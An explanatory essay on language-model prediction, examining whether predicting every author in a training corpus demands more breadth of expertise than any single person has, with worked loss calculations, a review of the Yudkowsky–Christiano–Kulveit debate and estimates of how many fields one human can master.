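# The Breadth of Expertise Needed to Predict Every Author in a Text Corpus

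## Predicting text that many people wrote

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text before it. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire much of their knowledge by being trained to do this. Developers give a neural network an enormous body of writing, called the corpus, and adjust the network until it assigns high probability to the text that comes next. The corpus includes court judgments, chemistry papers, sonnets, recipes and arguments on web forums, and the training score covers all of it. No single person could write competently in all of those fields. Some writers on AI have inferred that a system able to predict the whole corpus must have a breadth of expertise that no human has. Others reply that such a system would only combine skills that various people already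 have. Which view is right depends on what prediction requires.

### Tokens, probabilities and bits

A predictor is a system trained to give high probability to the next piece of text, whoever wrote it. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports an average of four to five characters per English token. Words in other languages often break into more tokens. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, whose 12 words make 27 tokens. It illustrates prediction with the phrase "so long and thanks for", after which a model with a toy vocabulary of four words might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

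In work published in 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess an English passage letter by letter and told them the right letter whenever they missed. He wanted to estimate how much information written English carries. Training a language model is similar, except that the model assigns a probability to every possible next token instead of guessing just one. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to mark them. After each token, the training program checks how much probability the model gave the right one and changes the network's internal numbers slightly so that it would have given more.

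The score in this game is the cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for giving low probability to the text that came next. The penalty for a single token is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave that token. *Parameter Golf* (2026), an account of a competition to build small language models, lists penalties of 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for 0.5, and about 6.6 bits for 0.01. If three tokens receive probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01, their penalties are 1, 2 and 6.6 bits. The loss is then 9.6 / 3, or about 3.2 bits per token, and more than two thirds of it comes from the third token. A few unexpected technical terms can therefore add more to the total penalty than a long stretch of predictable grammar.

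A compression program that used the predictor's probabilities could store the text in about as many bits as the predictor's total loss, so a lower loss means a smaller file. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* measures models this way on texts too recent to have been in their training data. In its November 2026 results, Google's Gemma 4 31B compressed new C++ code to 3.1% of its original size, mathematics preprints to 6.3%, BBC news to 7.5% and fan fiction to 9.1%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B did better on the mathematics (6.1%) and worse on the news (8.4%). Comparing one kind of text with another is risky, since code is more repetitive than fiction, but the figures do show which model predicts the same text better. A single average over all the columns hides the two models' different strengths.

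### A corpus as a mixture of authors

C4, a widely used web corpus, holds more than 365 million documents. Most carry no reliable information about who wrote them, and their authors differ in knowledge and beliefs as well as style. Predicting the text of an unlabelled document therefore involves uncertainty about both who is writing and what that person will write next.

Probability theory fixes the best way to combine them. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, state the rule for artificial languages, and it holds equally for authors. Weight each candidate source by how well it explains the tokens so far, then average the candidates' predictions under those weights:

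P(next token) = sum over authors of P(author, given the text so far) × P(next token from that author)

Each author's weight is proportional to that author's initial probability times the probability that he or she would have written the text so far.

For example, a predictor might start with even odds that a document's author is a geologist or a novelist. The next word is "subduction", the sinking of one plate of the Earth's crust beneath another. The geologist would have used it at that point with probability 0.01, the novelist with probability 0.0001. The probability that the geologist wrote the document is now 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0001), or about 0.99. If the geologist would write "zone" next with probability 0.4 and the novelist with probability 0.02, the combined prediction for "zone" is 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.02, or about 0.396, which is close to the geologist's 0.4. A predictor that kept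 to even odds would have given 0.21.

Uncertainty about the author adds few bits to the total penalty. Someone who knew from the start that the geologist was writing would have a total penalty of 7.97 bits on "subduction zone", while the predictor that had to work it out has 8.97. Starting from even odds between two authors can never add more than one bit, however long the document runs, and with a million equally likely authors the limit is about 20 bits for the whole document. Nearly all of the remaining loss depends on how well the predictor can anticipate what the geologist will write once it has identified the geologist.

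The formula describes the best possible output. It does not imply that a neural network stores a list of authors, and only experiments can show whether trained networks come close to the formula. Xie and Liang (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that language models infer a hidden concept behind each document, and that this explains why they can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, treated the hidden concept as an author. He generated an "incoherent encyclopedia" of 10,000 short documents by three types of imaginary author. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both, including the contradictions. He then trained a small network on the documents without author labels. A simple linear test identified the type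 of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of the statements the network produced came from that type's set. The network could act as any of the three types, but as a whole it had no consistent set of beliefs.

The toy world with three authors doesn't show what happens with thousands. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) uses artificial corpora in which each document's words are drawn at random from one of D hidden topics, each a fixed set of word probabilities. Part of the best predictor's loss comes from randomness that would remain even if the topic were known. The rest comes from uncertainty about the topic, and it shrinks exponentially as the document goes on. The length of text needed to identify the topic grows with the logarithm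 of D, so going from a thousand topics to a million only doubles it.

Learning what each topic looks like takes far more text. Cagnetta and Christensen calculated that the loss above the best possible value is proportional to DK/M, where D is the number of topics, K the size of the vocabulary and M the number of tokens in the training corpus, so twice as many topics require twice as much text. When they trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, the results followed this law closely. With too little text per topic, the networks learned a cruder rule, which estimates word frequencies from the document at hand and works just as well on topics that never appeared in training. The calculation with the geologist therefore assumes that the predictor has already learned a good model of how geologists write. For a field with few documents in the corpus, it may have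 to rely on what it can infer from the document itself.

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich tested an extreme case of that second route. They trained a network only on artificial sequences, with no human language, and then ran it on Wikipedia in six languages. Its penalty started at 8 bits per byte, the same as for a blind guess among 256 possible values, and fell to between 0.9 and 2.4 after a million bytes of context. Gemma's result on new English Wikipedia text is about 0.55 bits per byte, with at most 32,000 characters of context. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but it gives some idea of how much stored knowledge of human writing improves prediction.

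The evidence for the mixture picture is less direct in real text. Scheibner and colleagues ran four language models on web pages and found that the loss kept falling as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. They consider two explanations. The model may be inferring a hidden variable common to the whole document more and more precisely, or distant passages may depend on each other directly, as when a name on the first page recurs on the fifth. Both probably play a part, and the measurements do not separate them.

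The journalist Kelsey Piper tested whether a model could identify the author of a passage, and described the results in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, April 2026). Given 125 words of an unpublished draft about a television series, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author. It did the same with a school progress report and a 15-year-old college application essay. It failed to identify friends of hers who publish little, though it sometimes guessed other members of the same circle. One reader suspected that the model's training data included earlier accounts of Piper running this test, which would make her name an easy guess. Even so, a short passage can evidently narrow down the possible authors a great deal when the corpus contains enough of a person's writing.

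### Writing as one author and predicting any author

The geologist in the example has a much easier job than the predictor. She only has to write the next word, and whatever she writes is by definition what the geologist wrote. The predictor has to assign that word a high probability before seeing it, then do the same for the novelist's next word. Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) centres on this difference.

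Predicting text requires both ordinary subject knowledge and an understanding of people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 takes a grasp of long multiplication. The three, who work at Anthropic, also gave one of the company's models an unfinished story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, the colleague secretly wants the job himself and writes a lukewarm reference. The researchers compare such a model to a novelist, who has to work out the psychology of every character.

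A good predictor must also predict mistakes. If a document looks like a confused student's homework, the most probable next line may well be wrong, and a predictor that supplied the correct answer would have a higher loss. Andreas gives an example from a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The prompt described a bowling ball and a leaf falling in a vacuum chamber while a person named Pat watched. When the prompt introduced Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat correctly predicted both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, then added a correction. The model could supply the right physics in both cases, but the prediction it attributed to Pat changed with the description of Pat.

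A program can generate text from a predictor by sampling. It draws a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The sampling temperature adjusts those probabilities before each draw. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95, while raising it to 10 brings the probability of every word close to 0.25.

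### Base models and later training

A network that has only learned to predict text is called a base model, and almost nobody outside research uses one. The models that companies release have had further training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. Developers first train the base model on instructions paired with suitable responses. They then train it to favour the responses that people or other models rate more highly. Finally, they give it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and logic puzzles, and use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever earns a reward.

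Marks and colleagues describe most of this as selection. The base model can play a vast number of characters, and later training picks out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. They are unsure how complete that account is. A base model does well when it gives high probability to what the author wrote, right or wrong. The last stage, reinforcement learning, can instead reward the correct answer to a mathematics problem, even if no author in the corpus would have found it. When a released model outdoes every human on some task, later training may therefore be the reason, and the result on its own is weak evidence of what prediction alone can produce. The Opus 4.7 that recognised Piper was a released model, while Uncheatable Eval accepts only base models.

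The training task also does not describe what goes on inside the network. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares the task to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction without making every human thought about reproduction. A network trained to predict text could in principle develop any internal process that lowers the loss, including ones that look like reasoning.

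The people who wrote a text corpus have different kinds of expertise. The smartest geologist among them is probably a poor guide to case law, and the best novelist probably knows little chemistry. This complicates the common assumption that a system trained on human writing can get no smarter than the smartest people who wrote it, an assumption that *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) sets out to refute. If a base model learned to predict all of these writers well, it might think better than any human being, or it might only combine many abilities that different people already have.

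## The argument from breadth, premise by premise

The argument from breadth depends only on the fact that different authors know different things. It does not require any author to be a genius. Someone already has each piece of expertise, so the predictor would not have to discover anything new and would be unusual only in having every piece.

### Where the argument came from

Cleo Nardo's post *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* responds to a fellow party guest's suggestion that language models could not exceed human intelligence or knowledge, because they learn from text that humans wrote. "GPT-N" stands for any future model in OpenAI's GPT series. As Nardo explained the guest's reasoning, a network could predict human text by modelling the humans who wrote it, so it would never need to know the genome of the next pandemic virus, or a proof that no mathematician can find. Nardo answered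 that things other than humans also shape the text. If the web contains many games played by Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, then a network that could play at Stockfish's level would have a lower loss, even though a human posted the games. Nardo suggested thinking of the whole universe as the author of the internet, with humans as the part that touches the keyboard.

Breadth came up only in the comments on Nardo's post. One reader argued that human experts tend to specialise, so an AI system that matched any expert in that expert's own field would be far more capable than any particular person, even if it never combined two fields or generalised beyond them. The reader called this point "trivial", but it depends on several premises that the comment doesn't state.

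*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the best-known essay on the subject, is less about breadth than its opening suggests. In the essay, published on 8 April 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, asked readers to imagine predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He then asked whether the difficulty of this task tops out at the intelligence of the smartest human who wrote any of it. His examples were lists of large numbers followed by their prime factors, the results sections of scientific papers, news of events that nobody foresaw, the mistakes a particular person will make, and passages that somebody spent days polishing. He also imagined a mind that could partly foresee the next word in a string of nonsense after reading the speaker's entire social media history. Nearly all of these are single predictions that are hard in themselves, and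 a second field of expertise would not make them easier. In the comments, a reader called Ward A came closer to breadth with a comparison to a science fiction author who only wants to write better stories and ends up rivalling the top scientists in every field.

Later that month Connor Blake asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why a model trained on human writing would not approach human intelligence and level off. Someone replied with a list of five abilities that a perfect predictor of human text would have and humans lack: foreseeing events, reversing calculations that are easy in only one direction, working fast, extrapolating to text by someone slightly smarter, and "volume of knowledge". Human text covers more subjects than any single person has expertise in, so a system trained on it could have broader knowledge than any human. They added that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in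 March, might already have had such knowledge by some definitions.

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) treated the idea more formally. He listed specialisation as one of five ways a system that imitates people could outdo them. In one of his examples, a paediatric radiologist labels scans of children and a veterinary radiologist labels scans of animals. A model trained on both sets of labels could do better over the whole collection than either radiologist.

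### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The corpus contains expert writing from every field.
2. The best prediction of an expert's text uses what the expert knows.
3. The training score of a single predictor covers the whole corpus.
4. No person is an expert in every field.

The best possible predictor, the one with the lowest achievable loss, can therefore do something no person can.

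The claim about the corpus is roughly true, mainly because, as Cunningham points out, people tend to write about what they know. A model that predicts the typical answer to a question will therefore sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects, but also like an astrologer on astrology. When he asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos in October 2023, it listed them. Imitation should give poor answers on topics where the people who write most know least, which he thinks may be the case with conspiracy theories and partisan politics.

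Experts also know much that they never write down. Cunningham holds that most human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it to make judgments but cannot consciously access it. A text corpus has plenty of descriptions of surgery, but it probably lacks most of what surgeons have learned by feel about how hard to pull. "Every field" in the premise has to mean every field whose experts write, and only the part of their expertise that affects their writing.

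The claim that prediction uses the expert's knowledge has a mathematical core. Let X be the next token, C the text so far, and K some relevant knowledge, such as the melting points of common compounds. Then

H(X | C, K) ≤ H(X | C)

Here H, the entropy, is the lowest average penalty that any predictor could reach with the information listed after the bar. Extra information never raises this minimum, and lowers it whenever the information bears on what the author will write next. Suppose a chemist's report is about to state the temperature at which a sample melted. A predictor without any chemistry might assign equal probability to 16 values, for a penalty of 4 bits. A predictor with the compound's melting point might narrow the choice to two equally likely values, for a penalty of 1 bit.

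The inequality leaves open whether a system can acquire the knowledge from text. Blake doubted that it could, arguing that text carries little information compared with the minds that produced it. He compared the problem to a CT scan, which can find a tumour but lacks the resolution to show which gene mutated. This is a strong objection to the idea that a predictor could reconstruct someone's private thoughts or work out undiscovered laws of physics. It has less force against breadth, because much expert writing is meant to set out knowledge explicitly. If the corpus includes organic chemistry textbooks, a predictor doesn't have to infer the subject from faint traces. How much of that knowledge it would need to predict real documents is harder to say, and the answer probably varies a lot by field.

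The claim about the training score is true by construction, but the fields do not count equally. If Lᵢ is the average penalty per token in field i, and wᵢ is that field's share of all the tokens, the total loss is

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

A field that supplies one token in 100,000 has a weight of 0.00001. If a network learned that field well enough to cut its penalty there by a whole bit per token, its overall loss would fall by 0.00001 bits per token. The size of the share therefore matters a great deal for a real network, but it is irrelevant for the best possible predictor, since an avoidable penalty anywhere in the corpus would mean that some other predictor was better.

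Tokens within a document also count equally. Ward A's example is a sentence about a rainy day in Nairobi that breaks off just before the name of the country. People think the country is the knowledge that matters, and they design AI tests around such facts, but the training score gives the same weight to "rainy" and "capital". Ward A thought the older model GPT-2 had already passed human level at predicting almost all text, except for the small part that people focus on, such as the answers to mathematics tests.

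Few people would dispute that no one is an expert in every field, since a lifetime is too short to learn them all.

### One person and every text

Two statements about human expertise sound alike and differ only in the order of their parts:

- For every text, there is a person who has the expertise it calls for.
- There is a person who has the expertise that every text calls for.

Logicians would write the first as ∀t ∃p E(p, t) and the second as ∃p ∀t E(p, t), where E(p, t) means that person p, living or dead, has the expertise for text t. The first does not imply the second, just as a hotel can have a key for every door without having a master key. The first is close to true of ordinary writing, because whoever wrote a text usually had the expertise it displays, though texts with several authors are an exception. The second is false. The guest at Nardo's party was right that a predictor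 of ordinary human text needs no skill that humans lack, but concluding that it needs no more than a single human has would also require the second statement. The best possible predictor is a single system with the expertise for every text.

Suppose a corpus consists of geology, law and poetry in equal parts, and each human specialist has an average penalty of 3 bits per token when predicting text from their own field and 5 bits when predicting text from the other two.

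| Predictor | Geology | Law | Poetry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geologist | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.33 |
| Lawyer | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4.33 |
| Poet | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.33 |
| Generalist system | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Team of all three people | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The generalist system has a better average than any of the three people, yet it loses to the geologist on geology, to the lawyer on law and to the poet on poetry. The effect grows with the number of fields. If there were 100 fields of equal size, each specialist would average 4.98, and a system that scored 4.9 in every field would beat all their averages while being barely better than an outsider in any field. Beating every individual's average over the whole corpus is therefore a much weaker achievement than matching the experts in their own fields. Whether it counts as "superhuman" depends on the standard of comparison, and Cunningham distinguishes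 four.

The argument reaches a stronger conclusion about the best possible predictor. A system that could reproduce each specialist's predictions, and tell from the text which specialist's to use, would score about 3 in every column. Its only extra loss would be the few bits needed to recognise the field. The best possible predictor must do at least that well, so it matches the geologist, the lawyer and the poet, each in their own field.

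The predictor still need not do better than the team, because the argument compares it with one person, and people collectively already have all the expertise in question. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who criticised Yudkowsky's essay, called GPT-4 "width superhuman" in the same discussion because its task is roughly to model the written output of all humanity. He added that humanity would probably do significantly better than GPT-4 if each person studied one other person closely and predicted only what that person wrote.

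Even a sceptic about AI can accept this limited conclusion. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, says in *Why Encyclopedias Are Still Important* that language models are approaching the quality of their best training material and will not surpass it. He expects no "superhuman" intelligence from current technology, except in speed and "sheer breadth of knowledge".

### Three meanings of "at once"

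People who make the argument often say or imply that a predictor must have every kind of expertise at once. "At once" may mean that one system has all the expertise, that it has all of it ready at any moment, or that it uses several kinds together in a single prediction. The premises support these claims to very different degrees.

The premises imply that one system must hold all the expertise, because after training the same system has to produce the probabilities for a contract, a sonnet and a paper on proteins. But it could hold that expertise only in the sense that a university does, with different people knowing different fields. An engineer could train a thousand small networks on a thousand subjects, add a switch that picks the right one for each document, and treat the result as one predictor. Its loss would be low if its probabilities were good, because the loss depends only on the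 probabilities. The premises therefore do not establish whether the expertise is one connected body of knowledge or a thousand separate ones.

Having the expertise ready at any moment is a harder condition, and a person would fail it even with a long life and a good memory. Someone writing a document can look up a figure, ask a colleague or return to a paragraph the next day. Yudkowsky pointed out that people spend hours or days on much of what they publish, while GPT-4 had to predict each token in a fixed number of steps, which he put at around 200. His example was a rap battle that takes a person an hour to write. Kulveit replied that people can also improvise raps. Rappers can, but few people could improvise a tax opinion, and nobody could improvise one right after a topology proof and a laksa recipe.

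The limit on steps applies to each token, not to the whole document. When an author writes out the reasoning, the predictor can use every line already on the page and spread the work over many tokens. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, made a related point in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He said a model may have learned to copy the useful steps that people write down, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reason they do when people use them. He thought this would often be the best way to get economically useful work from a model. Such a predictor would need to be able to produce each expert's next step at any moment, which is less demanding than producing the expert's finished conclusion.

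Using several kinds of expertise together in one prediction is the most demanding of the three, but most documents don't require a combination beyond what one person could manage. A geology paper with a single author draws on geology, statistics, English and the customs of scientific journals, and that author knew all four. A document can require a combination that nobody has only if more than one person's knowledge shaped the same passage. A judgment in a patent dispute over a drug is one such document, if the judge's reasoning depends on what the chemists said in evidence. A paper by a historian and a statistician may be another. Papers from the large particle physics experiments, which can list thousands of authors, probably contain many sentences that depend on more than any one of those authors fully understands.

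A milder form of joint use occurs whenever the author's identity is uncertain. In the example of the geologist and the novelist, the best prediction before the word "subduction" appeared was an average of what each of them might write. Computing that average requires both sets of expectations for the same token, but it doesn't require applying the geologist's knowledge to the novelist's plot.

Users can also request combinations that are rare or missing in the corpus. Cunningham gives the example of a Shakespearean sonnet about a particular episode of a particular television show, and suggests that arguably no human could write one. This seems too strong, since a good parodist who had seen the episode probably could. The example is better evidence that a model has many skills ready than that it can combine them in a way no person could. He also cites a study of GPT-3 in Catalan, which made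 up only 35 million words, or 0.02%, of its training text. The model did fairly well at answering questions and writing in Catalan. Cunningham infers that it could answer questions in Catalan to which no Catalan speaker knows the answer. This may also be an overstatement, since Catalan speakers include experts in a great many subjects, but such a model would plausibly combine the language from one set of documents with the subject matter from another. Such requests test what the network has learned, but they don't show that it needed to make these combinations to score well in training.

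### What training rewards and what networks learn

In the argument from breadth, every part of the expertise the predictor needs exists in some person, and usually in a textbook as well. Most of Yudkowsky's examples instead involve text that can't be predicted well without an ability that no person has and no textbook in the corpus teaches. A hash function, for example, converts a text into a short scrambled code. Computing the code is quick, but the function is designed to make it practically impossible to work back from the code to the text. Anyone can write a web page that lists codes followed by the original texts, but nobody could predict the texts from the codes. The results section of a scientific paper is similar. As a comment on Nardo's post observes, people would not have needed to run the experiment if they could foresee the results. *How could an AI trained only on human data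 surpass humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds the case of Tycho Brahe, a sixteenth-century astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets night after night but never found the laws behind them. A system trained on texts up to 1601 would predict his journal better if it could work out exactly when Mars would appear to turn around and move backwards through the sky, so training would reward a scientific insight that Brahe lacked.

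A network may not acquire an ability even if training rewards it. The supplement's notes mention studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Christiano made the general point within an hour of Yudkowsky's essay appearing on the Effective Altruism Forum. He agreed that a GPT was best thought of as a predictor, and that in the limit it should become much smarter than a human. But he argued that a system can keep getting better at prediction almost indefinitely, and he saw little meaning in calling GPT-4's task hard while it was nowhere near the limit. The next day he compared the task to a version of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a program that wins a third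 of the time has done nothing impressive, because it could do as well by choosing at random.

Kulveit's objection, posted on 9 April 2023, was more detailed. He agreed that predicting the internet can require more than human intelligence, but he rejected one step in Yudkowsky's argument, the claim that a GPT's task is harder than being an actual human. Kulveit wrote that part of a human brain's work is predicting its sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. He gave the example of a friend who had analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider in work that led to the paper on the detection of the Higgs boson. To do this, the friend's brain needed a predictive model of the combined results of a very large number of particle collisions. With unlimited resources, Kulveit argued, both tasks roughly amount to understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood.

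On his account, humans and GPTs differ in the data they receive, how they are built and the limits on their resources. Both have to decide, in effect, which predictions are worth the effort. A limited system would waste resources by modeling a list of random words in detail or trying to foresee a particular person's random slips. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, but the difficulty of that task is very little evidence of how intelligent they are.

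The dispute resumed in 2024, when readers of the discussion site LessWrong reviewed the essay. One review repeated the complaint that the essay reached a correct conclusion through an invalid step. Another reader replied that the essay claimed only that a system is still rewarded for predicting text better after it reaches human level. A third said that predicting text is harder than being a human if "being a human" means being "as good as a human is at that task", and that the same is true of practically all tasks, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this. The critic did not dispute the claim about rewards but still objected to the step. Another reviewer thought that Yudkowsky had retreated from a bold claim to a safe one, and that Nardo's post defended the safe one better.

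The argument from breadth needs only the narrower claim, and breadth is the easiest case in which to see that the claim is true. A predictor that knew as much as the best-read person alive would still incur avoidable penalties in every field that person never studied, so further training would keep rewarding it for learning those fields. Kulveit's comparison with the senses does not change this. A human brain predicts what reaches one body during one life, which for most people includes very little tax law or marine biology, while the corpus contains what millions of people wrote about their separate lives and subjects. The two tasks may be equally open-ended in principle and still give a limited learner quite different things to learn.

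Christiano's encrypted game is also a better analogy for hashes than for breadth of knowledge. A player who has half broken the encryption may win no more often than one who guesses. But a network that has learned only the most common technical terms in geology already has a lower loss on geology papers than one that has learned none, and each further term or fact lowers the loss a little more. Because ordinary training proceeds by small adjustments, it is more likely to acquire wide knowledge than to learn to break codes.

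Kulveit's point about limited resources does apply to breadth. A network with room for only some of what the corpus contains will lower its loss fastest by learning common subjects first, and it may learn almost nothing about a field with a weight of 0.00001. Cagnetta and Christensen's finding that twice as many topics require twice as much text suggests the same. Real predictors should therefore be broad but uneven, with their worst gaps in fields that few people write about.

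The reward from breadth also runs out within each field. A forum user called titotal, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, imagined an advanced GPT trained on every chess game between humans and on none played by computers. It would learn to model how Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, would move at the top of his game. That would require a brilliant understanding of chess, but titotal expected the chess engine Stockfish to easily beat the GPT, because Stockfish is built to win and the GPT would be trained to match human moves. Similarly, once a predictor of chemistry papers has learned everything that chemists know and use in their writing, it can gain nothing more from their expertise. Any further reward has to come from predicting text that the chemists could not have predicted either, such as the results of their experiments.

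## How much expertise one person can hold

The fewer fields one person can master, the stronger the argument from breadth. If a gifted person could master half of all fields in a lifetime, a predictor covering every field would be only twice as broad as that person. Studies of chess players, inventors, polymaths and human memory suggest that the limit is far lower, probably a few per cent of the fields in a typical classification of research.

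### Ten years and 50,000 patterns

Psychologists have studied expertise in chess more closely than almost any other kind, because players have ratings and exact records of their games. In a 1973 *American Scientist* article quoted on the website Skepticality, Herbert Simon and William Chase wrote that nobody on record, including Bobby Fischer, had become a grandmaster with less than about a decade of intense preoccupation with the game. They estimated, very roughly, that a master had spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours looking at chess positions.

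Much of that time seems to go into learning familiar patterns of pieces, which psychologists call chunks. One common chunk is a castled king with three pawns in front of it and a knight nearby. Simon, Chase and their colleague Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, roughly the number of words a college-educated person knows. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this estimate was too high. If one chunk could represent the same pattern in white or black pieces, the number would fall by half, and it would fall further if a chunk could represent the pattern anywhere on the board.

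Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, tested Holding's idea with mirror images. Swapping the left and right sides of a position leaves every attack and defence intact, so players who remember only the relations between pieces should recall the mirrored position just as well. The 25 players recalled mirrored positions less well. A computer simulation that stored each pattern with its location also did worse, recalling 65% of the pieces in normal positions and 53% after a left-right swap. Gobet and Simon concluded that a pattern in a new place needs a new chunk, and they kept the estimate of 50,000 chunks. The simulation's recall rose only with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so each equal improvement required many more chunks than the last.

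The famous figures for chess are less firm than they seem. In an analysis of 14 studies described in The Wilson Quarterly (2013), the psychologist David Hambrick and colleagues found that more than 20% of the best chess players had become masters with 5,000 hours of practice or less, while many lower-ranked players had put in more than 10,000. Chang and Lane (2018), in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master*, argue that stronger players also calculate more and better than weaker ones, so stored patterns can't explain all of their skill.

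Expertise can be narrow even within chess. Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet compared players who specialise in different openings, the first phase of a game. The players did much worse on positions from openings they didn't play, where a grandmaster performed at about the level of a master.

### Specialists, polymaths and polyglots

The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything. Inventors can study for longer or specialise, and specialists have to work in teams. In his data, inventors' age at first invention, specialisation and team size all rose over time. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors were about six years older when they did their noted work at the end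 of the twentieth century than at the beginning. An older workforce could explain part of the increase, but Jones found that people also began to produce major ideas later in their careers.

Some people do work in many fields. The historian Peter Burke lists 500 Western polymaths since the fifteenth century in *The Polymath* (2020). One of the most famous, the English physician Thomas Young, produced early evidence that light is a wave, gave his name to a measure of stiffness in materials and helped decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs. Simon is a modern example. Besides studying chess players, he won the Nobel Prize in economics and the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Yet he described himself as a monomaniac whose one subject was decision-making.

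Burke distinguishes polymaths like Simon, whose subjects lie close together, from those who move between distant subjects over a lifetime. Counting a person's fields takes a lot of judgment, but even generous accounts rarely credit anyone with original work in more than about a dozen. Following a field's literature is easier than contributing to it, so the count would be higher if it included every field whose literature a person can follow.

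Languages are easier to count, though not to verify. Nineteenth-century accounts credit Cardinal Giuseppe Mezzofanti, a librarian in Bologna and Rome, with excellent command of about 30 languages and some knowledge of dozens more. In a study published in 2024, Saima Malik-Moraleda and colleagues scanned the brains of 34 polyglots, one of whom reported some ability in 54 languages. The world has about 7,000 languages, and a person with some ability in 54 may not be able to write a contract or a sonnet in most of them.

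### An estimate of 2,500 years

OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, sorts them into 26 fields and about 250 subfields, such as organic chemistry, geophysics, and literature and literary theory. Suppose expertise in each subfield takes ten years, about as long as Simon and Chase thought it takes to become a chess grandmaster, or as long as an undergraduate degree and a doctorate often take together. Learning the subfields one after another would take about 2,500 years.

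That total is too high if subfields overlap, as they clearly do. An organic chemist who moves into inorganic chemistry already knows the periodic table, laboratory practice and how chemists write. Suppose the first subfield in each of the 26 fields takes ten years and every later one in the same field takes two:

26 × 10 + (250 − 26) × 2 = 708 years

A 50-year career would cover not quite two of the 26 fields. The figure of two years is an assumption, and it may be too low for some skills. Evidence from chess suggests this, since even mirroring a position makes it harder to remember. But the conclusion hardly depends on the figure, because to fit all 250 subfields into 50 years, a person would have to learn each one in about ten weeks on average without forgetting anything.

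The list of 250 subfields is also too short to cover every kind of expertise in a large corpus. OpenAlex treats the whole of law as one subfield, although few tax lawyers could run a murder trial. It classifies research, so it has no category for writing fan fiction or repairing tractors, both of which have plenty of text on the web. It also doesn't count languages.

Reading the corpus would take longer still. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a recent model with 15 trillion tokens of training text. At three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 130,000 years to read it once. Much of that text is repetitive, so the figure is a better measure of the corpus's size than of how much there is to learn.

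### Bits in people

A person might run out of memory as well as time. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 how much people's memories contain, and *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words or short passages of music, then took a test minutes or days later. The tests could detect even vague memories, for example by offering several choices. Comparing the scores with those of people who had never seen the material removed the effect of lucky or intelligent guesses. Landauer converted the difference into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

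Someone who can pick out a picture from about 4,000 equally plausible ones has retained 12 bits, since 2¹² is 4,096. If they studied the picture for six seconds, they retained two bits per second. Landauer found rates close to this for every kind of material he tested. At that rate, a person would retain somewhat more than a billion bits over a lifetime, or a few hundred megabytes, though Merkle thinks the estimate is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

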